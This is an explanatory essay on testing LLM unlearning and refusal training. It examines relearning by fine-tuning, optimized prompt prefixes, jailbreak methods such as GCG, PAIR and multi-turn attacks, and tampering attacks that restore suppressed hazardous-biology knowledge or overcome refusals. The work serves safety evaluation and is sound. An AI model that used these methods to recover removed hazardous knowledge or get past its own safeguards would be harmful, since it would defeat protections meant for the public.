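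Retraining data sometimes contains the answers to the test questions. In an early study of Harry Potter unlearning, Lynch and colleagues retrained the model on the first three books. Hu and colleagues point out that those books contain direct answers to some of the test questions, such as who Harry's friends are. A model never trained on Harry Potter could learn the same answers from the books.

Other testers have treated fast recovery as a sign that the knowledge had survived. Deeb and Roger object that this approach has no reliable baseline, because nobody knows how fast a model without the knowledge would have learned the answers. Some unlearning methods are also designed to slow fine-tuning, so slow recovery doesn't prove the knowledge is gone.

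### Removal measured in bits

Deeb and Roger write their standard for removal as

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where θ stands for the weights after the original training, U(θ) for the weights after unlearning, and Y for the answer to a question. The answer counts as a random variable because the fact could have been otherwise. If the World Health Organization was equally likely to have been founded in 1948 or 1949, Y contains one bit. The mutual information I is 1 if the weights reveal the year completely and 0 if they reveal nothing about it.

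A tester can't calculate I directly, because that would require rerunning history with a different founding year. But if a method predicts many such answers from the weights better than guessing, and has no other source for them, that shows I is above zero. For questions with four equally likely options, each answer contains 2 bits. If the method gets 70% of them right, Fano's inequality implies that the weights hold at least 0.64 bits per answer on average. Accuracy no better than guessing is weaker evidence that the information is missing, because the weights may hold it in a form the method can't use.

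### Retraining on some facts and testing others

To rule out other sources of the recovered knowledge, Deeb and Roger take facts that can't be inferred from one another and randomly split them into two groups, T and V. The developer unlearns both groups, then the tester retrains the model on T and scores it on V. If unlearning put a shared block on all the facts, retraining on T can weaken that block, but it can't teach the model the facts in V.

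They applied this to 785 major events of the 20th century, divided into five groups of 157. Four groups, 628 facts in all, formed T, and the fifth formed V. Suppose the release of Pac-Man is in T and Juan Carlos's accession is in V. The unlearning uses plain sentences, such as "Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975." The retraining and scoring use multiple-choice questions, which for the accession offer 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978. The tester retrains the model on the Pac-Man question and the other 627 in T, then checks whether it chooses 1975 for the accession.

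Retraining can also improve a model's handling of multiple-choice questions, so the researchers gave the original model the same retraining. They then calculated

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the retrained unlearned model) / (accuracy on V of the retrained original model)

The experiments, mainly on Llama 3 8B, covered RMU, gradient difference and a third method that trains the model on all the wrong options for each question. Among versions that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on the retain set, the recovery rate was above 88% for the event years and for two sets of existing questions, one from MMLU and one from WMDP, so most of the information was still in the weights.

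The ratio doesn't subtract correct guesses. If the retrained original scored 80% and the unlearned model 70.4%, the recovery rate would be 88%, but subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores would lower it to 83%. A model with no knowledge would still have a recovery rate of 31%. The uncorrected rate therefore overstates recovery slightly at 88% and much more near 30%, where removal is much closer to complete than it looks.

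Stronger unlearning did not remove the dates. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until the model's accuracy on the retain set, the material it was supposed to keep, fell to 25%. Retraining on T still brought back much of its accuracy on the event years.

The test can miss information if the model blocks each fact separately. To make this more likely, Deeb and Roger taught a model randomly generated birthdays by training only the first half of its layers. They then froze those layers and unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, so the information had to remain in the first half. The retain set contained other people's birthdays, so the model had to hide some birthdays while still giving others. Its accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on T raised it to 83%. The test can therefore detect information that is hidden fairly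 selectively, although Deeb and Roger say it is unclear how well this result applies to more natural cases.

### Facts added by fine-tuning

Random birthdays are useful because one person's birthday can't help a model guess another's. Deeb and Roger checked this by retraining a model that had never seen any of the birthdays. Its best accuracy on V, across six learning rates and six passes through the data, was 31.2%. Random guessing would average 25%, but with 157 questions, the best of 36 independent sets of guesses would score about 31% or 32%. The 36 results weren't fully independent, so selection may explain a little less than this, but the control gives no clear sign that T taught the model anything about V.

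The disadvantage is that no model knows invented birthdays, so the researchers had to add them by fine-tuning before testing unlearning. This changed the result for gradient difference and training on wrong answers, which had recovery rates below 35%, while RMU's rate was still high. If the original model scored close to 100%, rates below 35% are near what the model that had never seen the birthdays could achieve. A developer who tested only on the birthdays might conclude that gradient difference removes knowledge, although it left most of the event years in place.

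Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does, which would make fine-tuning easier to reverse with further training. This would fit the thin wrappers that Jain and colleagues found, but the evidence comes from a single dataset. If they are right, benchmarks like TOFU that first teach a model invented facts overstate how well unlearning would work on knowledge from pretraining.

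An earlier version of the study shows how sensitive such tests are to small errors in the dataset. In that version, a few names in the birthday dataset appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining recovered the unlearned information. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, the researchers replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for two unlearning methods, gradient difference and training on wrong answers.

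### Higher scores without earlier knowledge

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that fine-tuning can raise a model's score even when it has no knowledge to recover. They made 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU, on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly. The model couldn't have known about these authors beforehand, so the fine-tuning must have taught it something that helped on unseen questions.

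Feng and colleagues attribute the increase to spurious correlations in the dataset. For example, the correct options might tend to be more detailed than the wrong ones. The dataset also has ten questions per author, so a training question could give clues about a test question unless the split kept each author's questions together. The model may also have become better at answering multiple-choice questions. Any one of these would make a modest gain on held-out questions poor evidence that the knowledge survived.

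This objection is weaker against Deeb and Roger's result. They compared the unlearned model with an original that had the same retraining, and their birthday control stayed close to guessing. The same control is hard to run on the event years, because most capable models already know many of them. If the wrong options cluster around the correct year, a model could learn to pick a year near the middle. But the birthday questions also offer four years each, and the control gained little from any such pattern. The pattern also would not easily explain recovery rates above 88%, because choosing at random between the two middle years can't score above 50%.

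Feng and colleagues' second objection is that recovery depends on the format of the retraining data. They took one model unlearned with NPO on multiple-choice questions and another unlearned with RMU on running text, then retrained each on harmless biology in both formats. Recovery tended to take fewer examples when the retraining format matched the unlearning format. A tester who doesn't know how the developer did the unlearning might therefore miss knowledge that a different format would recover. This makes a failed test less informative, but it doesn't suggest that a successful test taught the model the answers.

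### How much a prompt can carry

Prompt attacks don't change the weights, so they seem to avoid the problem of teaching the model new knowledge. Łucki and colleagues say that their methods other than fine-tuning can only reach knowledge that unlearning preserved in the weights. One of these methods put an optimized prefix of 100 tokens before every question. The researchers fitted the prefix on six WMDP-Bio questions that the original model answered correctly and the unlearned model answered wrongly, then scored it on the full 1,273-question test.

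| Model | Without the prefix | With the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 53.9% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 46.0% |
| DPO (refusal training) | 27.9% | 49.0% |

Feng and colleagues reply that the prefix itself might contain the answers. The model's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so choosing 100 of them can encode

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

They estimate the information needed for 55% accuracy on about 1,300 four-option questions as

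1,300 × log₂ 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

The arithmetic is correct, but the second figure is too high because it ignores guessing. A prefix that encoded the answers to 490 questions and left the model to guess the rest would also score about 54% and need only 980 bits. The most efficient coding would need only about 350 bits. A 100-token prefix therefore has more spare capacity than Feng and colleagues claim.

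However, capacity only limits what a prefix could contain. To encode the answers to the other 1,267 questions, the search would also need a source for them, and the answers to the six questions it used amount to only 12 bits. If the rest came from the unlearned model, the knowledge was still in its weights, which is what Łucki and colleagues set out to show.

The original model is a more troubling possible source of new knowledge. Łucki and colleagues assumed access to it, and part of their objective pulls the unlearned model's internal representations towards the original's, so some knowledge could in principle pass from the original model into the prefix. But the search compared the two models only on the six questions, and nothing in the objective rewarded storing answers to the others. It is therefore much more plausible that these prefixes recovered surviving knowledge than that they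 contained answers to the whole test.

Feng and colleagues tried to show that a prefix can inject knowledge. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on the WMDP-Bio test until it overfitted, then optimized a prefix for that model on seven questions. When they put this prefix before the test questions, the ordinary model's score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, or about 177 more correct answers.

This search could draw on a model trained on the answers to the whole test, which Łucki and colleagues' search could not. But its objective covered only seven questions, so it isn't clear that the prefix contained the answers to the others. The ordinary model may have known more biology than its initial score reflected, and the prefix may have helped it choose the right letter. Fitting a second prefix on the ordinary model, using the same seven questions, would help separate these explanations. If that prefix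 produced a similar gain, the overfitted model's knowledge of the answers would not be needed to explain the result.

In the experiment, a prefix added 14 points to the score of a model that had not been through unlearning, so some of the 24-point gain on the RMU model could come from better test-taking. Running the same prefix on the original model would roughly indicate how much, although that model already scores 64.4% and has less room to improve.

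Feng and colleagues recommend that testers state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information an attack may add. A useful budget would count the tokens in a prefix and also list every model and every answer the search could use. Choosing the prefix with the best test score also uses answers, but choosing one of 1,024 prefixes adds at most 10 bits.

### Models that never had the knowledge

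The most direct control is to run the same attack on a model that never had the knowledge. If that model ends up with the same score as the unlearned model, the attack probably taught both of them the answers. If the unlearned model gains much more, the difference is evidence that some of its original knowledge survived unlearning.

Building this control usually means training another model, which is expensive at realistic scale. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same kinds of data, some with documents related to biological threats and some without. One of their filters removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. They released the models and suggest using them to study unlearning. A tester can apply unlearning to the unfiltered model, then retrain it and a filtered model on the same text and compare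 the results. The filter may have missed some relevant documents, in which case the filtered model would also recover a little knowledge and the comparison would understate what survived unlearning.

*UNO* (2025) illustrates why the control matters. It retrained unlearned image generators on 20 examples of what they were supposed to have forgotten and compared them with generators trained without those images. Every unlearned model recovered more than the control on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, but less than the control on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Without the control, a tester might have treated any return of the forgotten digits as a failure of unlearning. Each result comes from a single run scored on 128 images, so small differences may be noise.

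Even a good control can mislead if the tester uses the wrong questions. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compared 820 candidate unlearned models with matched models that had never seen the facts targeted for unlearning. According to the paper, comparing the models' predictions on wording used in training can give a candidate a better score for keeping residual knowledge, so the main comparisons use paraphrases that appeared in neither the training nor the unlearning.

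### Independent facts and matching formats

When no such model is available, a tester depends more on the facts being independent. Removing exact duplicates isn't enough, because two different questions can rely on the same information. Deeb and Roger found such pairs in WMDP, including two versions of a question about the same program in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee. They used text similarity to remove close matches and discarded questions that tested a skill, which left 785 of 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. Most of the discarded questions probably wouldn't have caused leakage, but the strict filter made it less likely.

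The best retraining data is closely related to the forgotten subject but doesn't contain or imply the answers to the test questions. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, retrained models on text that lacked the information needed to answer the test questions. The models recovered more when this text overlapped more with the data used for unlearning. With random birthdays, it is easy to ensure that the retraining data doesn't reveal the test answers, but the model has to be taught the birthdays first by fine-tuning. Real facts don't require that step, but it is harder to choose retraining facts that don't imply the answers.

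If the facts are split suitably, failure to recover the held-out ones can also be informative. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) gave an attacker part of the forget set and found that retraining recovered little beyond those facts. This result would be expected if unlearning had removed the rest, although separate blocks on each fact could also produce it. In another test, retraining raised forget-set accuracy to 58% in a model unlearned with a competing method, even though that method was designed to resist recovery from harmless data. Such a comparison helps show that the attack can succeed when there is knowledge left to recover.

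Testers also need to control for the format of the retraining material. A tester can retrain the unlearned model on the same material, once as questions and once as running text, then do the same with the original model or one that never had the knowledge. If all the models improve by a similar amount on multiple-choice questions, they have probably learned the format. If the unlearned model recovers far more knowledge in one format than in the other, testing only the second would miss some of it. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting results across formats for this reason.

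### Open-ended answers

Multiple-choice tests can give different results depending on how the tester reads the answer. The tester can compare the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D, or the average log-probability of the words in each option. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning restored unlearned models to roughly their original accuracy when answers were scored by letter but not when they were scored by wording, particularly after NPO. A model may associate the correct fact with a letter without assigning a high probability to the fact's wording.

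Letter scoring also made the optimized prefix look much more effective. Feng and colleagues report 53.9% accuracy on letter answers but 26.3% on open-ended answers, where the prefix helped little. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because guessing produces 25% on the letter test and usually far less on open-ended questions. The small gain on open-ended answers is more informative, and it suggests that the prefix did little to help the model state what it knew.

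To limit the effect of test-taking shortcuts, O'Brien and colleagues selected a subset of WMDP-Bio questions that is less vulnerable to them and made a fill-in-the-blank version in which the model can't compare the options. A gain that appears in both versions is harder to attribute to a habit such as choosing the longest option.

Another check, the adversarial compression ratio, divides the length of an answer by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it exactly. If the shortest prompt for an eight-token answer is four tokens, the ratio is 2. On a sample of 100 WMDP-Bio questions, the median ratio was 2.50 for the original model, 1.25 after RMU and 1.58 after NPO. A higher ratio leaves less room for the prompt to spell out the answer, although a fluent model can complete some phrases without knowing the fact.

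Even with this measure, the result depends on how the tester summarizes the data. Feng and colleagues also counted how often a sufficiently short prompt produced the exact answer, and by that count the NPO model did better than the original. They suggest treating success on memorization tests as strong evidence that information is present, and failure as inconclusive.

### The whole recovery curve

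Measuring accuracy after each pass through the retraining data can reveal differences in learning that a single score at the end could miss. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) fine-tuned a language model to match medical terms with their identification codes. The model stopped improving by the tenth pass on pairs that were already latent in it, but continued to learn the others through the twentieth. As in Jain and colleagues' story experiment, a control shows how fast a model can learn the material without prior knowledge of it.

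Curves are especially useful for skills, because a tester can't divide a skill such as coding into independent facts. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much useful information a model absorbs from its training examples. Before training on each example, the tester records the model's loss on the correct answer, which equals the number of bits needed to encode that answer using the model's predictions. After training, the tester measures the model's average loss on new examples. Excess description length (EDL) is

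EDL = Σ(ℓᵢ − L_final)

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and L_final is the average loss on new examples at the end.

Suppose two models each train on 100 examples, starting at a loss of 2 bits per answer and finishing at 0.3. The first already has the skill in its weights, so its loss stays at 2 for five examples and then drops to 0.3. Its EDL is 5 × (2 − 0.3), or 8.5 bits. The second model's loss falls steadily over all 100 examples, which gives an EDL of about 85 bits. Their final losses are the same, but the second model needed about ten times as much information from the examples.

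Donoway and colleagues show that the expected EDL is zero when the labels are random, because memorizing them doesn't help the model on new examples. They also argue that a single example can resolve many bits of uncertainty about which rule the model should follow. A surprising label can do this, but a yes-or-no label supplies at most one bit on average. It is more useful for testers to know that a model may need only an example or two to select the right skill if it already has that skill among a few candidates.

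Learning the answer format can also produce a sharp early drop in loss, so Donoway and colleagues recommend calculating EDL only on the tokens that contain the answer. EDL also depends on the training algorithm, so comparisons between models should use the same one.

Another approach to skills is to train the model with random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning and proves that the rewards contain no information about which replies are correct. If the model improves on new problems, the rewards can't have taught it the answers. The proof covers only the rewards, so a tester still has to check the training prompts for clues and avoid using final test scores to choose the best version of the model.

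A model could learn slowly even if the skill were still in its weights. A method designed to resist fine-tuning could keep the loss high for many steps, which would produce a large EDL. To check for this, the tester would need a control model with the same resistance to fine-tuning but without the skill.

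## Predicting prompt attacks from internal tests

Knowledge that survives in the weights is a direct danger when anyone can download the model and fine-tune it. People who use a model through an online service usually can't change its weights, so the developer mainly needs to know what those users could extract with prompts. An internal test would help with this if the developer could learn something from its result about prompt attacks that nobody has tried yet.

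Che and colleagues ran the main experiment on this question, with five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks on 65 unlearned versions of one model. They make two claims, which need different evidence. For model i, let pᵢ be the largest rise in its score from any prompt attack, and tᵢ the rise from a tampering attack. Tampering bounds prompting if

tᵢ ≥ pᵢ for every model i

A tampering attack predicts vulnerability to prompt attacks if the models whose scores it raises most also tend to be the ones whose scores prompt attacks raise most. An attack that added 45 points to every model's score would be an upper bound on any prompt attack that added less, but it couldn't be used to tell which models were most vulnerable to prompts. An attack that always added half as much as the best prompt attack would predict that prompt attack's effect perfectly, but it wouldn't be an upper bound because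 its own effect would always be smaller.

### Sixty-five versions of one model

The researchers used eight methods to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to forget hazardous biology. Each method used 1,600 passages from a forget set and up to 1,600 Wikipedia passages as the retain set. The researchers saved eight evenly spaced checkpoints from each method's training, which gave 64 models. They added a 65th, a public model from the developers of tamper-resistant training (TAR).

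Three of the eight methods are new here. Representation noising (RepNoise) pushes the activations for harmful text towards random noise. Erasure of language memory (ELM) trains the model to imitate someone who doesn't know the subject. PullBack & proJect (PB&J) learns projections of the activations that harm performance on the forget set the most and other outputs the least.

Two of the prompt attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, use gradients to choose which tokens to swap. BEAST builds up a string by keeping the candidates that score best under the model's own token probabilities. In PAIR, a second language model writes a prompt and revises it based on how well it worked. The fifth attack is a short text the researchers wrote by hand.

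The tampering attacks were an embedding attack, a hidden-layer attack, pruning and three kinds of fine-tuning. Benign fine-tuning trained a LoRA adapter on Wikipedia text. The other two kinds trained on biology papers, one updating a LoRA adapter and the other updating all of the model's weights. Each attack had to work on any question. The embedding and hidden-layer attacks each took 600 forward passes, compared with thousands for GCG and AutoPrompt.

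### The unlearning score

A model may do badly on hazardous biology because it has forgotten the subject or because training has damaged it so much that it does badly on everything. Che and colleagues therefore gave each model an unlearning score:

S = [(B₀ − B) − (U₀ − U)] / (B₀ − 0.25)

B is the model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio, U is its general ability, and the subscript 0 marks the original model. The denominator is the largest useful fall in accuracy, from the original 0.70 to the 0.25 expected from guessing. A score of 1 means that the model guesses on hazardous biology and has lost nothing else. General ability combines three tests:

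U = MMLU/4 + AGIEval/4 + MT-Bench/2

AGIEval consists of questions from human exams. MT-Bench rates longer written replies, and it has twice the weight of the others because it is the only one that measures fluency.

Representation rerouting lowered B to 0.26 and U from about 0.65 to 0.64, so it scored (0.44 − 0.01)/0.45, or 0.96. Gradient difference lowered B to 0.25, but its MT-Bench result fell from 0.78 to 0.13, and it scored only 0.17.

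The researchers weighted their main correlations by these scores, so a model that scored 0.8 counted four times as much as one that scored 0.2. This is sensible, since nobody would deploy a model that can't write fluently. But TAR, the method that resisted tampering best, produced models with low scores, so the correlations provide the least evidence about it.

### What the attacks recovered

The table shows the checkpoint with the highest unlearning score for each method. The last three columns are accuracy on WMDP-Bio.

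| Method | Unlearning score | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 0.96 | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 0.95 | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| PB&J | 0.85 | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| RMU | 0.84 | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RepNoise | 0.78 | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| RMU with LAT | 0.73 | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| Gradient difference | 0.17 | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| TAR | 0.09 | 28% | 29% | 36% |

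For representation rerouting, the best of the five prompt attacks raised the model's score by 2 points, to 28%, while the best tampering attack raised it by 40, close to its original 70%. A developer who used the tampering result to predict the effect of prompts would have greatly overestimated it. The difference was also large for the other methods except TAR, with tampering adding 31 to 47 points and prompts adding 1 to 14.

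The table alone can't tell us whether the bound is very loose or the five attacks missed much better prompts.

The best tampering result also predicts vulnerability to prompts poorly in this table. Across the eight methods, the gains from prompts and from tampering have a correlation of about 0.4, or 0.07 without ELM. Excluding TAR, RMU lost least to tampering but was the second most vulnerable to prompts. A developer who chose a method for an online service by its tampering result could therefore pick one that is vulnerable to prompts.

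### The attacks that predict

The evidence that internal tests can predict prompt attacks comes from milder attacks on all 65 models. Success with the embedding attack, the hidden-layer attack, pruning and benign fine-tuning tended to rise with the success of prompt attacks. The correlations had p-values near zero, which would normally make chance an unlikely explanation. But Che and colleagues note that the models aren't independent, so they treat the p-values only as a rough guide.

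The bounding claim depends on different attacks, the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology text. A plausible reason is that pruning or a little training on Wikipedia probably restores knowledge only where the suppression is fragile, so the result varies with how fragile it is. Fine-tuning on biology papers restores knowledge in almost every model, so it is better for setting a bound but worse for telling models apart.

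Che and colleagues use the five prompt attacks as stand-ins for unforeseen attacks because nobody had trained the unlearned models against them. But the researchers knew all five when they designed the study. For a harder test, co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran a proprietary attack whose details the other authors didn't have.

The correlations with this attack were weaker, and only those for pruning and benign fine-tuning still had p-values near zero. The embedding attack's result is disappointing given its theoretical advantage, but this version used only a limited perturbation at a few fixed positions.

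### How the checkpoints create correlation

Part of the correlation could come from saving checkpoints throughout training. The researchers tuned each method so that the model lost its biology knowledge gradually. An early checkpoint retains most of that knowledge, so no attack can raise its score by much, while a late checkpoint has lost far more that an attack could recover. Any two attacks that work will therefore tend to produce larger gains on late checkpoints than on early ones.

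Suppose three checkpoints score 60%, 45% and 26%, down from an original 70%. Tampering raises each to 66%, while a prompt attack recovers a tenth of what each lost.

| Score before attack | Gain from tampering | Gain from prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 points | 1 point |
| 45% | 21 points | 2.5 points |
| 26% | 40 points | 4.4 points |

The two gains have a correlation of exactly 1, but both depend only on how much the model had forgotten. A developer could have predicted the prompt attack's result from the unlearned model's ordinary test score, without running internal tests.

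Weighting by the unlearning score reduces this problem by making early checkpoints count for less, but doesn't remove it. A more convincing analysis would compare models that had forgotten roughly the same amount, or show how much the tampering results improve a prediction based on the starting score. The benchmark table comes close to the first approach because all eight models start between 24% and 32%. But it reports only the best tampering attack for each method, so it doesn't show how well pruning or benign fine-tuning would have done.

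### Three components and eleven attacks

To see whether the attacks exploit the same weaknesses, Che and colleagues made a table of results with a row for each of the 65 models and a column for each of the 11 attacks. They applied principal component analysis, which finds a few combinations of attacks that account for most of the variation between models. Three combinations accounted for 89% of it. If the attacks had been unrelated and their results equally variable, three combinations would have accounted for 27%.

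They conclude that different attacks exploit related mechanisms. But they don't mention rescaling the columns, and if they didn't, attacks with large gains would have had more influence than attacks with small ones. Suppose the gains from two fine-tuning attacks have a standard deviation of 15 points, the gains from the other nine have a standard deviation of 3, and none of them are correlated. Three components would still explain 86% of the variation, so the 89% by itself is weak evidence for their conclusion. The first component did in fact separate the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology text from the other attacks.

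The correlation between any two prompt attacks was between 0.78 and 0.97. Tampering attacks were generally less correlated with one another and with prompt attacks. When the researchers grouped the attacks by similarity, pruning and benign fine-tuning were close to the prompt attacks that don't use gradients. LoRA and full fine-tuning were less similar to each other than prompt attacks were to hidden-layer attacks.

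Five prompt attacks provide much less than five times the evidence that one does. If they all miss the same weakness, a bound that holds against all five may still fail against a sixth that works differently.

### Exceptions to the bound

The better of the LoRA and full fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best of the five familiar prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. Fine-tuning also matched or beat an unfamiliar attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of the models. The second result is more relevant because the bound is supposed to cover attacks that evaluators haven't seen.

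Some details of the comparison also favored tampering. For GCG and AutoPrompt, the researchers generally reported the average over several attack strings, including strings found on other models, rather than the best one. For tampering, they took the better of two attacks. PAIR normally writes a new prompt for each request, but here it had to find one ending that worked on every question. This made it easier to attribute a gain to the model's own knowledge, but a real attacker can reword each question.

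The number of models also makes the bound look better tested than it was. With 65 independent models and one exception, the 95% upper limit on the exception rate would be about 7%. But the 65 models came from only eight methods, and neighboring checkpoints are nearly the same model. If we count each method once, the best tampering attack won in all eight cases in the benchmark table, but eight independent trials without an exception would still leave an upper limit of 31%.

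The eight methods aren't fully independent either, because every model started from the same weights. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) tested whether prompts that got past one model's refusals also worked on another, for all 380 ordered pairs of 20 open models. No pair of models with highly similar internal representations showed weak transfer. So if one version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct resists a prompt attack, it's not very surprising when a closely related version resists it too.

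### Predicting the worst case

An evaluator who has already tried some prompt attacks will want to know whether they would learn more by also tampering with the model. Che and colleagues tested this with linear regression, predicting a model's worst result under any of six prompt attacks, including the institute's, from its results under a small set of attacks. They fitted each regression on all but one of the unlearning methods and tested it on the one left out. In the main analysis, they also excluded one prompt attack at a time from the predictors.

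With four predictors, including tampering attacks among the candidates raised r from 0.77 to 0.83. This is a modest improvement, which the appendix gives as a rise of 0.05 to 0.1 in R², the share of variation explained. That range fits if 0.77 and 0.83 are correlations, which would mean R² rose by about 0.10, and also if they are R² values, which would mean it rose by about 0.06.

Some of the improvement may come from having more combinations to choose from. The researchers reported the best combination of prompt attacks alone and the best combination of attacks of either type. There are 5 ways to choose four predictors from the five prompt attacks, and 330 ways to choose four once the six tampering attacks are added. The 330 combinations include the original 5, so the best result among them can't be worse.

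A similar problem affects the finding that the five best sets of three attacks each contained at least one tampering attack. Of the 220 possible sets, 200 contain at least one, so five sets picked at random would all include a tampering attack about 62% of the time.

Che and colleagues think their analysis probably understates the value of tampering. The results of the two strongest prompt attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, had a correlation of 0.88, so when the regression left one out, the other supplied nearly the same information. A truly new attack may not resemble any known one so closely.

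Adding tampering attacks didn't consistently help when the researchers predicted each prompt attack's result, instead of only the worst one, and averaged the accuracy. They suggest that prompt attacks already predict one another well because they work in similar ways. If this comparison also used the best combinations, the lack of consistent improvement suggests that choosing the best combinations doesn't fully explain the gain in predicting the worst result.

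The best set of three predictors had a typical error of about 4.5 percentage points. The appendix gives the error as 0.0453%, but that is less than one question on a 1,273-question test, so it almost certainly means 0.0453 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best prompt attacks in the benchmark table added only 1 to 14 points, so an error of 4.5 points could make a fairly resistant model look vulnerable, or the reverse.

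### A different biology test

The UK AI Security Institute also had its own test of potentially dangerous biology capabilities. Models that scored higher on WMDP-Bio tended to score higher on this test, with a correlation of 0.64. WMDP-Bio scores therefore account for about 41% of the variation in scores on the institute's test.

To examine the remaining variation, Che and colleagues fitted a line that predicted each model's result on the institute's test from its WMDP-Bio score. They then checked whether tampering success on WMDP-Bio was related to the difference between the actual and predicted results. The relationship was weak for every tampering attack except pruning and benign fine-tuning.

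They conclude that tampering can be informative about other attacks on the same task without being informative about other tasks. This considerably limits the method's practical use, because developers use WMDP-Bio as a proxy for a real hazard they can't safely test. If the result doesn't carry over well to a second biology test, it is uncertain how well it would carry over to the real hazard.

### Refusal-trained models

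The researchers repeated the experiment on nine models that others had trained, all based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct: the original model, seven versions trained further to refuse harmful requests, and one version trained to comply with everything. They measured success as the rise in the StrongREJECT score, which rates how fully and convincingly a model complies with a harmful request.

Tampering overcame the refusals of every safety-trained model. The better fine-tuning attack matched or beat the best prompt attack on eight of the nine models. The exception is not very worrying, because that model was trained to comply and had no refusals to remove.

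There was no clear correlation between tampering success and the success of the best of the five prompt attacks. Nine models are too few for this to be strong evidence that tampering can't predict prompt attacks. The correlation would have to exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so a moderate one could easily go undetected. Three components explained 96% of the variation between attacks, but nine models allow at most eight components.

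Che and colleagues also used Cascade, a proprietary attack from Haize Labs that runs over several turns of conversation. Tampering success correlated well with Cascade's success, though only across the same nine models. However, tampering did not usually exceed Cascade, so the bound failed for the most powerful prompt attack in the experiment.

They attribute this to Cascade being more advanced and using several turns, while their tampering attacks used single requests. It might be fairer to test the tampered model in multi-turn conversations too. But a developer who wants a conservative estimate for a chatbot has to account for such conversations, and a single-turn tampering test doesn't seem to do that.

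### Later prompt attacks

Che and colleagues released their 64 checkpoints, so other researchers could test the bound with attacks that weren't in the original study. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested the last checkpoint from each method on WMDP-Bio questions that they had reworded, translated or put unrelated text in front of.

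One kind of unrelated text raised the ELM model's score from 33% to 55%. The best of the five prompt attacks in the original study had raised it only to 38%, so those attacks did not reveal a large weakness that could be exploited without optimization. The new score is still well below the 71% that tampering reached. The two studies may have used different ELM checkpoints, since the starting score was 24% in the original study and 33% in the new one, but the gain was also larger in the new study, at 22 points compared with 14.

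For ELM, then, the bound looked loose in large part because the prompt attacks were weak. The other seven models gained less than 4 points from any of the changes. Representation rerouting stayed at about 33%, so its gap remains unexplained. Jang and colleagues also found that the same text worked on ELM versions of three other base models, which scored between 47% and 59% with it. They didn't run tampering attacks on those models, so we can't tell from these results whether the bound holds there.

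The stand-ins can be even weaker for refusal training. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) compared several prompt attacks on a model protected by circuit breakers (also called representation rerouting). One older attack succeeded on 3% of the harmful requests, while a newer one succeeded on all of them. An evaluator who checked a bound only against the older attack would have learned very little about the newer one.

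### Evidence from other models

As of October 2026, no replication of the full experiment on a different base model is known. The closest independent test, which concerns refusal, appeared at about the same time as the original. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) looked for low-compute tests that could predict how well a model resists a set of prompt attacks that takes much more compute to run. They used 33 open models from several families, including Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen.

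The slow test combined six attack methods and tried 727 prompts for each of 300 harmful requests. The attack on a request counted as a success if any prompt worked. The test took almost half an hour of computing per request, compared with about five seconds for an embedding attack. The researchers also tried two other quick tests, one that forced the reply to begin with a cooperative phrase and one that sent the harmful request unchanged.

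Embedding attacks predicted the results of the compute-heavy test well, with a linear correlation of 0.87. This is useful support for Che and colleagues' predictive claim because it covers many more models, from more than one family. But simply sending the harmful request predicted the models' ranking on that test better, with a rank correlation of 0.94 across model families, compared with 0.79 and 0.90 for the other two low-compute tests.

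Sending the request unchanged generally worked less than 5% of the time on robust models, but the small differences in success rate still predicted how the models would do under much stronger attacks. Beyer and colleagues found that an evaluator needs at least 50 requests to measure those differences reliably. With fewer, many models show no failures, and the embedding attack ranks them better. With a large enough test set, an evaluator may therefore not need to look inside the models to find out which is most robust.

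This result reinforces the concern about starting scores in Che and colleagues' experiment. A tampering test has to be compared with the easiest alternative, not just with having no information. The result doesn't directly contradict their findings, since refusing a request and lacking the knowledge to answer it are different problems. An unlearned model that guesses on every question also gives the evaluator less information than one that occasionally complies.

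The strength of the internal attack must also be chosen carefully. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) found that unrestricted embedding attacks nearly always succeeded, whatever defense the model had. Limiting the size of the perturbation would have helped little, because successful attacks barely changed the length or direction of the embedding vectors. The researchers instead limited the fraction of numbers in each vector that the attacker could change, and varied that fraction.

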